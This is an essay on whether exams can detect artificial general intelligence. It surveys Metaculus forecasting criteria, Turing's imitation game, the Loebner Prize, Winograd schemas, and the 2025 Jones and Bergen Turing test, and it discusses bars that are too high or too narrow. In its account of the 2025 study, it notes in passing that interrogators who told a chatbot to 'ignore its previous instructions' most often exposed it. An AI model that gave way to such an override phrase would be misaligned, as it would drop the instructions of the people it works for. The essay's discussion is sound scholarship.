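# Exams as tests of artificial general intelligence: where the bar should lie and how to choose a test

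## The exams in dispute and what they ask for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with the general competence of a human being. Researchers, companies and forecasters want to know when such a system exists, and some propose using an exam to find out. One well-known proposal compares a machine with graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science. Most adults would fail a graduate physics exam, but they can hold down a job, find their way around a strange city and learn a card game from a friend, and they count as generally intelligent if anything does. The proposal would therefore require a machine to show human-level competence by passing an exam that most people with that competence would fail.

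Part of the trouble is that people who agree that AGI means matching humans at most tasks can still disagree about which tasks count and which humans set the standard, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes. OpenAI's Charter, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On that definition, a system has to beat people rather than match them, and only work with economic value counts.

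A narrow system performs well in one field or type of task and poorly outside it. A chess engine is narrow because it beats every human player but can do nothing else. A superintelligence is an AI system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The chess engine is superhuman only at chess, so it is neither an AGI nor a superintelligence.

Exams for AGI are threshold tests. The people who set them take a pass to show that the system is an AGI. They base the pass mark on the performance of a reference population, such as all adults, graduates, specialists, or the single best person alive. Such a test can fail something that is generally intelligent (a false negative), as the physics exam would fail the ordinary adult, or pass something that is not (a false positive), as an exam made up of chess problems would pass the chess engine. Nobody seriously disputes that the adult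 is generally intelligent or that the engine is not, so anyone who designs a test can try it on these two, at least in thought, before turning to machines whose status is in doubt.

Some of the most explicit exams of this sort come from Metaculus, an online platform where people forecast whether or when an event will happen. Forecasters need written terms so they can agree afterwards on whether it did. Three of the platform's questions concern machines that match human intelligence, and each has drawn more than a thousand forecasters.

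### Parity with graduate students

The oldest of the three is a live contest that a Metaculus author who uses the name Anthony proposed in *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (2016). *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a market on the betting site Manifold, reproduces the protocol.

Three expert interviewers examine one machine and three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The students come from the top 25 research universities, and someone other than the interviewers picks them. Over two hours, the machine and the students get the same questions by text, image, speech or other electronic means. The interviewers choose questions that favour the humans and may invent new ones as they go. A disinterested third party then scores the answers blind. The machine passes if it outscores at least two of the three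 students.

All four candidates may use the internet, but none may consult another person, and the machine under test must not be available online. The last condition presumably stops the students from asking the machine the exam questions. It is no longer enough, because other AI systems are now easy to reach online. The creator of the Manifold version therefore had to add a rule against consulting them, and asked the administrator to try to remove AI-written answers from search results.

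The protocol specifies only who the humans are and leaves the subject matter to the interviewers, though people often describe the exam as a physics, mathematics and computer-science paper. The interviewers might well draw on the students' own training, since that is the obvious way to favour them. They could equally spend the two hours on puzzles that any ten-year-old can solve and machines tend to get wrong, in which case the students' degrees would hardly matter. How much the exam demands therefore depends a good deal on who the interviewers are.

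### The "weakly general" question

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, replaced the live contest with a fixed list. The full wording survives in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). A single software system has to meet four criteria:

- It must reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges hold a typed conversation and try to tell the machine from a person. The standard is the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a chatbot competition for a program that judges could not tell from a human over text.
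- It must score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the Winogrande collection. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense. In "the lorry could not get under the bridge because it was too tall", "it" means the lorry; change "tall" to "low" and it means the bridge. People also score above 90%.
- It must reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on a full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college-admission exam, in a version from about 2015 to 2020. In 2016 that meant a score of 600. The system may work only from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams, although other mathematics problems are fair game.
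- It must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, on the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

Anthony adds that the system must be "unified". It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for instance, or name the objects on the screen while it plays. He intends this to stop a developer from combining four specialised programs and entering them as one, not to test introspection. The requirement is a sensible guard against the chess-engine problem, but an incomplete one, because a single integrated system could still be good at these four things and poor at most others.

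The question can resolve without anyone sitting an exam, because a confident and credible statement from the developers is enough. If people contest it, the author and two AI experts of his choosing vote.

### The "first general AI" question

Metaculus has a harder follow-up question, which this section calls the strong question. Its Turing test lasts two hours, participants can exchange images and audio as well as text, and judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the humans. Passing one such test is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider it well designed. The system must also show general robotic ability by assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, given suitable hardware and instructions written for people.

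The other two criteria are written tests. One uses MMLU, a question-and-answer set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers a wide range of academic subjects. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy from March 2026, gives the pass mark as an average of 90% across all the subjects. An earlier wording, which appears in Manifold's mirror of the Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also required at least 75% in every subject. Without that minimum, a system can do very badly in one subject and make up the difference in others, so the edit relaxed the demand for both breadth and skill.

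The last criterion requires the system to solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises. Only its first answer to each problem counts, and the program must pass every test case. A "unified" clause applies here too.

The two lists differ in their reference populations as well as in difficulty. Anthony describes the weak question's tasks as "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human", and the strong question's tasks as merely "completable by at least some humans". The first phrase names a recognizable population, although the 75th-percentile SAT mark fits it poorly, since about three quarters of the students who take the test score below that mark. The strong question's phrase excludes almost nothing, because it covers even feats that very few people can manage, such as running a marathon in little over two hours. It is also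 unclear whether one person must be able to do all four tasks, or whether a good conversationalist, a model-builder, a polymath and a programmer could each do one. In the second case, the bar is the combined ability of several talented people.

### What machines have achieved so far

None of the three questions is known to have resolved. Metaculus still listed the weak and strong questions as open at some point after mid-May 2026, with median forecasts of 2027 and 2030. The parity question was open in November 2025, when Anthony's page showed a 96% forecast that parity would come before 2040. Metaculus resolves whole questions rather than single criteria, so any claim that a machine has met "three out of four" criteria is unofficial.

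The best-known count is by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he wrote in February 2026 that GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. This count is generous because those passes belong to three different models, and the weak question requires one system. The difference probably matters little in practice now, since newer models are unlikely to be worse with pronouns than GPT-3 was, but somebody would still have to run all the tests on one of them. Blockchain.News cautions that independent confirmation varies from claim to claim. It also misreports the SAT criterion as a score of 75% rather than the 75th percentile.

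The Turing test is less settled than the count suggests. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls it the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one, in which judges can search for weaknesses instead of following a fixed set of questions. Metaculus's administrators have likewise interpreted the Loebner standard as requiring reasonably well-informed judges. Commercial chatbots have an additional handicap. A judge can ask how to make a chemical weapon and immediately recognize a chatbot by its stock refusal, so the system can fail regardless of its intelligence.

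Blockchain.News reports that GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile on the SAT in 2023, well above the required mark. The limit of ten SAT papers in the training data is harder to meet. Developers train large models on huge quantities of web text and rarely publish an inventory, so it is hard to believe that a current model has seen fewer than ten papers, and even harder to prove it. Testing the model on a newly written paper would remove the worry about memorised answers, but it would not satisfy the criterion, because Anthony specified papers from about 2015 to 2020. A forecaster who had relied on the clause could fairly object to waiving it.

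The remaining exam is *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the candidate for a pass is a September 2026 run by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release that month. Such a run is believable, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises the model as state of the art at operating computers, which also involves reading a screen and choosing what to press. But deciding whether it passed would require a first-hand record of the rooms explored, the hours used (including failed attempts) and the information the model had besides the picture. Without one, it is safer to treat the run as a claim than as a pass.

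Even with a full record, people could disagree about whether pauses are allowed. Large models take time to decide on a move, and the simplest remedy is to freeze the game while they do. In notes on GPT-4, the software designer Andy Matuschak was confident that a specially tuned version could manage the first three criteria, but he doubted it could manage the game because the model answered too slowly to play in real time. The criterion allows "the equivalent of" less than 100 hours of real-time play, which can be read in two ways. The phrase probably reflects how researchers train game-playing programs, which run through the game much faster than a person would, so it makes sense to convert their practice into human hours. On that reading, only time inside the game counts and pauses are harmless. Someone who thinks the point of an action game is to react in time will read "real-time" more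 strictly.

It is also unclear what it means to "learn" the game, since a language model may have read walkthroughs before its first attempt. Anthony capped the number of SAT papers but set no explicit limit on reading about the game, though "just visual inputs" may rule it out.

For the strong question, the multiple-choice set is the criterion that current models most plausibly meet, but its questions have been public since 2020, so the models' training data may include many of them. The racing car task differs from the other criteria because it requires hands. A system could do every office job and still fail it. Some people will regard hands as a proper requirement of general intelligence, while others will see them as an incidental matter of hardware.

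### Two separate faults

Critics of these exams make two complaints that are easily confused. One is that the bar is too high for people, because the pass mark comes from such an able reference population that ordinary, generally intelligent adults would fail (a false negative). The other is that the content is too narrow for machines, because the tasks sample so little of what people do that a system without general competence could pass (a false positive).

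Critics have called the strong question both too demanding and too weak. To Matuschak, its criteria look like "a weak ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, rather than an AGI. He thinks GPT-4 was already a weak, slow and amnesiac AGI, because on short intellectual tasks it generally did at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager. The opposite worry prompted Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*. Its creator suggests that a rigid model, unable to develop new capabilities for itself, might still satisfy every criterion. That example matters more than the market's price, which stood at 76% in favour of "too weak", because with only seven traders that figure is weak evidence.

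These critics do not contradict each other, because an exam can require more than most people can do and still leave out most of what they do all day. Apart from the Atari game, the tasks in all three questions take a few hours at most, or little more for the model car, so none of them would show whether a system can keep a project going for a month. Not every critic of an AGI standard has both faults in mind. In September 2026, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objected to a list of ten requirements from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus because several of them looked more like superintelligence than AGI. That objection is about difficulty, so a broader choice of tasks would not answer it.

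The remedies can also work against each other. If Anthony had set the SAT mark at the 25th percentile, many more people would pass, but so would many more programs that can do only school mathematics. If he had instead kept the mark and added chemistry, law and music theory, a narrow program would find it harder to pass, but so would nearly every adult, because each extra paper is another chance to fail.

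## Tests proposed since 1950 and who could pass them

Both faults predate Metaculus. Most of the tests of machine intelligence that researchers have proposed since 1950 would either fail the ordinary adult or pass a system not much broader than the chess engine.

### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game because he did not want to settle it by defining "machine" and "think". A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before if a machine took the man's place.

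The pass mark is therefore a human performance at the same task. If men fool the interrogator in 30% of games, the machine must do so in 30% too. Turing separately predicted that, by around the year 2000, machines would play well enough to leave an interrogator with no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction, though many people remember it as the rule for passing. The University of Reading used those figures as a pass mark in 2014, when it announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) regards that as a misreading. It adds that the chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more tolerant of its limited conversation.

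Turing thought the game tested general ability because a conversation can turn to anything, so the machine would have to imitate people in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavor" (quoted in Jones and Bergen, 2026, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*). The philosopher Daniel Dennett later went further, arguing that nothing could win the game fairly without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things.

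The main objection to Turing's imitation game is that people are poor judges. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum introduced ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules, and some users credited it with understanding. In 1972 doctors found it difficult to tell transcripts of Parry, a program that imitated a paranoid patient, from transcripts of a person. Neither program could do anything else. Another objection is that the game is unfair to machines because they have to lie. A brilliant machine that answered truthfully would lose as soon as the interrogator asked what it was.

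In Turing's imitation game, an adult in the woman's role only has to be herself. The man's role is harder because he has to impersonate a different kind of person, which many thoughtful people would do badly. Turing's scoring allows for this, since the machine only has to do as well as the man. Most later versions leave out the man and the woman and have a person and a machine both claim to be human. These versions are easier to run, but the person no longer has to impersonate anyone, while the machine still does.

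### Chess and Deep Blue

Chess looked like a better-defined target. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the early chess programs, said that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes this passage and a 1976 prediction by the statistician I. J. Good that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. The expectation was reasonable at the time, because a chess game has too many possible continuations to examine them all, and strong players seem to rely on planning and judgement, which are useful for much else.

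IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions on specialised hardware. It could not have played draughts. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts how chess then quickly lost importance in discussions of intelligence. Beating Kasparov was a very poor test of general intelligence, because a narrow system passed it and almost nobody alive could have.

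### The Loebner Prize

In 1991 Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, started an annual contest for chatbots. According to Temtsin and colleagues, each judge at first talked to one contestant at a time, on a single topic the contestant had chosen, and ranked the contestants by how human they seemed. The best program won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. This was much easier than Turing's game, and the restriction to one topic took away the judge's freedom to ask about anything, which had made his game look general.

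From 1994 the contest also offered the silver medal that Metaculus later took as its standard, and a gold medal. The silver medal was worth $25,000 to a program that convinced half the jury, and the gold was worth $100,000. The organisers had originally meant to award the $100,000 for success in a typed conversation, but changed their minds because some chatbots were making considerable progress at the game without showing any capacity for thought. For the gold medal they instead required a "Total Turing Test", which a machine needs senses and a body to pass. MIRI expected the final terms to involve half an hour of free conversation, with sound and pictures as well as words. Nobody ever won either medal, and the last contest took place in 2019.

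Ordinary adults took part as the human contestants, and they did not always pass. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber recorded that three judges at the first contest mistook a woman for a computer. She knew a great deal about Shakespeare, and at least one of the judges thought no human could know so much about him.

### Experts, workers and "any intellectual task"

In 2003, Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that reason like specialists, proposed a version of Turing's imitation game for experts. An eminent scientist, engineer or doctor competes with the machine, and another expert in the same field judges. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations, as one would with a colleague, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell it from the human expert. Feigenbaum wanted to test reasoning separately from small talk and everyday common sense, which he considered much harder to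 build into a program. He did not claim that the test covered all of intelligence.

The Feigenbaum test is useful for that purpose, but as a test of AGI it is both very hard and narrow. Nearly every adult would fail it, as would the judges in any field but their own, yet a program that knew only medicine could pass.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote of "strong AI" with the full range of human intelligence. People often summarize his standard as the ability to perform any intellectual task that a human being can. No narrow system could meet it, because it requires breadth. But "a human being" is ambiguous. If it means a typical adult, the standard is roughly what most people mean by AGI. If it means any human being at all, the machine has to read Akkadian, prove theorems in number theory and compose string quartets, among everything else people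 can do, and no person has ever met that standard.

Kurzweil's phrase is also a definition with no examiner or pass mark. When he made a bet in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, he needed a test that a third party could check, so they settled on a Turing test with two-hour interviews. The bet runs until 2029.

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in 2005. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs people do, but they do not have to replace anyone. According to MIRI, he added this qualification partly because many present jobs will disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. He thought jobs were a good measure of human-level intelligence because they are a large part of what people use their intelligence for. He also suggested measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably, which would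 give a designer more information than a pass or fail.

MIRI suggests making the test exact by listing economically important jobs and choosing a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American lorry driver's licence. It concedes that this is a little unfair, since probably no single person could pass them all. But it argues that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a whole lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI could learn much faster than they could. That is a fair point about what an AGI could do, but the test then compares an AGI with a hypothetical talented person who has several hundred lifetimes to train.

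Narrow systems could also pass the employment test, because Nilsson wrote of "programs" in the plural. A thousand specialised programs could do a thousand jobs between them. Nilsson hoped for a general system that people could teach to do any job, but the wording of his test does not require one.

### Coffee and college

As MIRI recounts, Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, predicted in a 2007 interview with PC World that no robot would ever make coffee in a stranger's home. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleagues turned the prediction into a test in 2012. The robot has to enter an average American home, identify the coffee machine, find the coffee in a cupboard and work out what the buttons do. Kitchens differ in many small ways, so the robot should need some general understanding of how people arrange their homes.

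Most adults could pass the coffee test, including many who have never drunk coffee. People who cannot use their arms would fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence, but otherwise the bar is about right for a typical-human standard. The test's weakness is that it covers only one chore, so a company could pass it by training a robot on thousands of kitchens, even if the robot could not do something as similar as boiling an egg.

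MIRI describes a similar case with Google's early driverless cars. An AI scientist of the 1960s might well have taken such a car as a sign of AGI, because it has to act on its own at speed in a complicated world. Google made the cars work partly by mapping almost every road and parking lot in the country in advance. Similar preparation could help a coffee robot, so the house has to be unfamiliar. A video of a robot operating a machine that its developers had picked would prove little.

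Goertzel's own "robot college student" test would be much harder to prepare for. The robot enrols at a university, takes classes as human students do and earns a degree. Over several years it would have to learn unfamiliar subjects, work with other students and meet deadlines. Few of the other tests last nearly as long, so this one would catch a system that performs well for an hour and then loses track.

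Most adults have no degree, however, so the typical person would fail, or at least has never passed. Much also depends on how "in the same way as humans" is interpreted. A language model that was trained on the textbooks can do well in many written exams, so a university that assessed it only in writing might give it a degree without finding out whether it could learn.

### Winograd schemas and the search for a successor

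By 2015 many AI researchers wanted to replace Turing's test. The 2014 announcement about Eugene Goostman had suggested that a program could do well on it by dodging questions and playing a character. Gary Marcus, Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso organised a workshop called Beyond the Turing Test in January 2015, and the journal *AI Magazine* devoted an issue to the subject in 2016. Contributors proposed school science exams, assembling furniture from instructions, and batteries of different tests, and they broadly agreed that no single test would be enough.

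The most developed candidate was the Winograd schema, the pronoun puzzle that Metaculus later used. Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed it in 2011 as a replacement for Turing's test. The machine has to choose between two possible meanings, so it cannot change the subject or make a joke, and nobody has to judge whether it seems human. Levesque thought the puzzles tested something general because solving them could require knowledge of almost anything, from the height of bridges to the motives of town councillors. He also advised against sentences that a program could solve just by checking which words tend to occur together.

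Almost every adult who reads the language can pass this test. At the first competition, in New York in 2016, the best program got 58% right, far below the 90% the organisers required. About three years later, language models specially trained on such puzzles were scoring around 90% on the best-known collection. Critics then found that many of the sentences did contain clues in their word associations after all. Researchers built Winogrande, a much larger collection, partly to filter out those clues, but later models did well on that too. The pass mark suited people, but a system could reach it with little ability beyond reading short English sentences.

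### The 2025 Turing test

Turing's game is still better known to the public than any of these successors. The strongest result on it came in March 2025, when Jones and Bergen released an experiment that they published in a journal in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human competing with the machine.

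The interrogator held two chats side by side for up to five minutes, one with a person and one with an AI system, and then chose which was the person. The median conversation had eight messages. The AI system's score is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human, so 50% means the interrogators did no better than chance.

The main candidates were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Jones and Bergen tested each with two sets of instructions. In the plain version, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they supplied the rules and some recent news. The persona version added the character of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They also entered an older model, GPT-4o, and a version of ELIZA to check that the interrogators could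 recognise a weak program.

| System and instructions | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, plain | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
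| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

Real people won only 27% of their games against GPT-4.5 with the persona, so they would fail the test if the pass mark were 50%. Jones and Bergen attribute this to interrogators comparing each candidate with their own idea of what people are like, which a machine can fit better than a person does. They suggest that the people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play a slangy introvert.

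The persona made a large difference. Without it, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and did not score significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen do not think this undermines the pass, since every program needs instructions and a model with none would identify itself as an AI. That seems right, but they chose the persona after trying five prompts on seven models, so people did part of the work of figuring out what seems human. Bergen makes a similar point in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying that the models can appear human but are perhaps less able to work out what that would take.

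The interrogators rarely tested intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing had in mind questions on subjects such as mathematics and chess. Interrogators who said something bizarre, or told the candidate to ignore its previous instructions, were right most often. A candidate's ignorance was one of the more reliable signs that it was human, much as knowing too much about Shakespeare had counted against the woman in 1991. ELIZA won some games because interrogators thought an AI would not be so rude. These details support Jones and Bergen's conclusion that the game now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence.

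Because five minutes is short, the researchers repeated the experiment with 205 new participants, who had to talk for the full 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, only marginally better than chance, and Llama won 56%. ELIZA did worse than before. The extra time evidently helped people spot a crude program but not a good one, at least in conversations of up to 15 minutes.

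Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result with GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They set no time limit, because Turing had not, and also ran the man-and-woman game to provide his benchmark. All but one of the participants identified the machine. The rules may explain some of the difference, but the model and its instructions probably explain more. Its instructions were to write formally and in no more than two sentences, which is not how students usually chat. Jones and Bergen also mention earlier three-party tests in which people identified older models more than 90% of the time.

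Jones and Bergen did not strictly apply Turing's criterion, since they had no men posing as women for comparison. Including them would probably not have changed the verdict on GPT-4.5, which fooled the interrogators in 73% of games. It would have failed only if the men had fooled them more often.

In other versions, the result depends heavily on the people and the setting. *Who are you?* reports that in an online game with two-minute chats and more than 1.5 million players, people recognised a bot only 60% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed in Finnish, although the researchers had expected Finnish judges to do better than American ones because models have much less Finnish to learn from. It also describes a test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about the physical side of climbing.

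Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, split imitation into six tasks, including conversation, word association and guessing where a person would look in a picture. They ran 72,191 tests with 37 AI systems. Scoring each task separately is more informative than giving a single verdict on whether a system seems human, though all six tasks still measure how closely it resembles people.

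### The tests side by side

The answers in the middle columns are judgements about the tests as their proposers worded them. In the last column, "open" means that no pass is generally accepted.

| Test | Year | Proposer | Demand | Could most adults pass? | Could a narrow system pass? | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | 1950 | Turing | Fool an interrogator as often as a man posing as a woman does | Yes in the honest role, perhaps not in the machine's | Yes, if it is good at short chats | Several models pass short versions; a pass under Turing's exact rules is in dispute |
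| Chess | 1958 | Newell, Shaw and Simon | Play successfully, which came to mean beating the champion | No | Yes | Deep Blue passed in 1997 |
| Loebner gold medal | 1991, new terms in 1994 | Loebner | Fool judges with senses and a body as well as words | Yes | Unlikely | Nobody won it before the last contest in 2019 |
| Feigenbaum test | 2003 | Feigenbaum | Pass as a leading expert to another expert | No | Yes | Open |
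| "Any intellectual task" | 2005 | Kurzweil | Do whatever intellectual work a human being can | Yes or no, depending on which human being | No | Open, with no agreed exam |
| Employment test | 2005 | Nilsson | Be able to do economically important jobs | No, if one person must do them all | Not alone, but many together could | Open, with no agreed list of jobs |
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | Levesque | Resolve ambiguous pronouns by common sense | Yes | Yes | Language models reached about 90% by 2019 |
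| Coffee test | 2012 | Goertzel and colleagues, after Wozniak | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home | Yes | Yes, with enough training on kitchens | Open |
| Robot college student | 2012 | Goertzel | Attend university and earn a degree | No | Unlikely, unless the university assesses only on paper | Open |

### Moved goalposts or poor proxies

People gave chess, typed conversation and Winograd schemas more weight as tests of intelligence before machines mastered them than afterwards. GPT-4.5's passing of the Turing test "barely made the news", according to Scientific American. Many people see this as a double standard. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever a machine masters a skill thought to require real intelligence, people reclassify that skill as mere mechanism so that humans remain special.

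Four academics at UC San Diego made a similar charge in a 2026 comment in the journal *Nature*. Johnson, writing for the university, names them as Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, David Danks and Leon Bergen, who is not the Bergen of the experiment. They think AI has already reached human level. According to ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까*, they complain that critics retreat a little after every success and predict failure at the next step. They consider this closer to a determination to keep doubting than to a scientific theory. They also say that a decade ago people would have accepted an AI as human-level if it could pass school exams, hold a decent conversation and do simple reasoning.

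That last claim may be true of the general public, but it is much less true of specialists. A decade ago they were looking for a replacement for Turing's test because they thought a program could pass it by trickery.

The timing of an objection is a good way to tell whether critics have moved the goalposts or the test was a poor proxy. An objection deserves suspicion if it appears only after a machine has passed, but not if critics raised it decades earlier. MIRI quotes a warning that Newell, Shaw and Simon added to their own claim about chess in 1958, that some trick as unlike human thought as the wheel is unlike the leg might play excellent chess and explain nothing about the mind. They did not foresee such a trick, but their description fits Deep Blue rather well. Similarly, ELIZA had shown that human judges were weak almost sixty years before GPT-4.5, and Loebner's organisers stopped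 offering their largest prize for the typed game before any program had won it.

The complaint that critics moved the goalposts is stronger for Winograd schemas. Levesque designed them to resist word statistics, and critics discovered how many clues the sentences contained mainly after language models began to do well. Still, the critics were right to look for a flaw, and they found one. Levesque's 2011 prediction that models would need common sense to pass was not a good enough reason to insist that they had it.

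So most of these tests were poor proxies for general intelligence, and passing them established less than their proposers had hoped. The critics are also at fault when they reject each test only after it is passed and never name one in advance, because nothing could then prove them wrong. Money now depends on how AGI is judged, too. Under a contract that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, an expert panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and Scientific American asks how the panel is supposed to decide.

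What replaces a failed test also matters. After Deep Blue, attention moved to Go, a more complex board game, and between 2015 and 2017 the program AlphaGo defeated the world's best players. Go was a harder test than chess but no broader, so just as many people would fail it, and another machine that could only play a game passed. Scientific American notes that machines now have to solve doctoral-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make fortunes on the stock market, and is sarcastic about the idea that this is what it means to be human.

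## The view that ordinary people should be able to pass

Very few people can do doctoral-level mathematics or write prizewinning fiction, and some writers on AI think this alone makes such feats unsuitable as tests of AGI. Lenthall-Cleary (2025) makes this case bluntly in *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Ordinary people are the standard examples of general intelligence, yet almost all of them would not qualify under the definitions Lenthall-Cleary objects to.

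### Why a failure would prove so little

A test that most people would fail, such as the graduate physics exam, gives mostly false negatives, because people who fail it are still generally intelligent. A machine that fails may be generally intelligent too, so the result doesn't settle whether it is. But passing is enough to establish AGI if only a generally intelligent system could do so well.

If few generally intelligent beings could pass an exam, failing it is only slight evidence that a machine lacks general intelligence. Suppose that 1% of generally intelligent beings would pass and that no other being would. Someone who thinks a machine has a 50% chance of being generally intelligent should lower that to 49.7% after seeing it fail. If 90% of generally intelligent beings would pass, the same failure should lower it to about 9%.

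This arithmetic treats the machine as if it were another person, which is the weakest point of the argument. Most people fail a graduate physics exam because they never studied physics. A large language model has probably read more physics textbooks than any physicist, so if it still failed, that would be a reason to doubt its ability to learn from what it reads. A failure can therefore be informative when the examiner knows what the machine had a chance to learn and compares the result with that. But a machine that had learned only from children's books and family videos might be as clever as most adults and still fail.

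In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject the premise that human intelligence is general. They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people overlook the rest because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, but writing a program that easily beats him is no longer particularly difficult. On this view, he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are all bad at it.

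Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They think the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

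The argument about tests holds whether or not people are really general, because it relies only on the usual meaning of AGI, in which machines are compared with people. If people are not really general, then a machine that matches them is not general either, and AGI is a bad name for it. But an exam that most people fail would still be a poor way to find out whether the machine matches them.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped to popularise the term AGI, adopted the human standard after first trying to define intelligence without it. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that his early work tried to define intelligence across all possible environments and gave more weight to the simpler ones. But how simple an environment is depends on the computer used to describe it, and no computer is uniquely right for this, so even a universal definition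 requires a choice about which tasks matter most. Legg came to think that the most natural choice was to emphasise the kind of environment people live in, since human intelligence certainly exists and has changed the world.

### How "anything a human can do" becomes a superhuman demand

Lenthall-Cleary thinks that most of the excessive definitions come from a modest-sounding requirement that an AGI should be able to do anything a human can do on a computer. As with Kurzweil's "any intellectual task", how demanding this is depends on which human is meant. Writers can present AGI as a human-level milestone and then call it distant because current models fall short of a standard that hardly any human meets. The same ambiguity is in Hassabis's definition of AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", which Goldfeder and colleagues quote.

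A test based on jobs can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that a machine counts as an AGI once it can replace people in more than half of the jobs they do now. This threshold might be meant to match the number of jobs an average person could do after some training. But nobody alive can do more than half of all jobs, let alone do each as well as the people who hold it. A machine with the abilities of any actual person would therefore fail the test, although a superintelligence would pass.

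One reply is that a person could learn many of those jobs. Working a till or a simple assembly line takes only a few weeks to learn, and jobs like these employ a great many people, so someone given a few weeks for each might become able to do the work of half of all workers. The reply is much weaker if "half of all jobs" means half of all occupations, because surgeons and air-traffic controllers then count as much as cashiers. It also relies on what a person could learn to do, one job at a time, rather than what they can already do, so the machine should get the same chance to learn.

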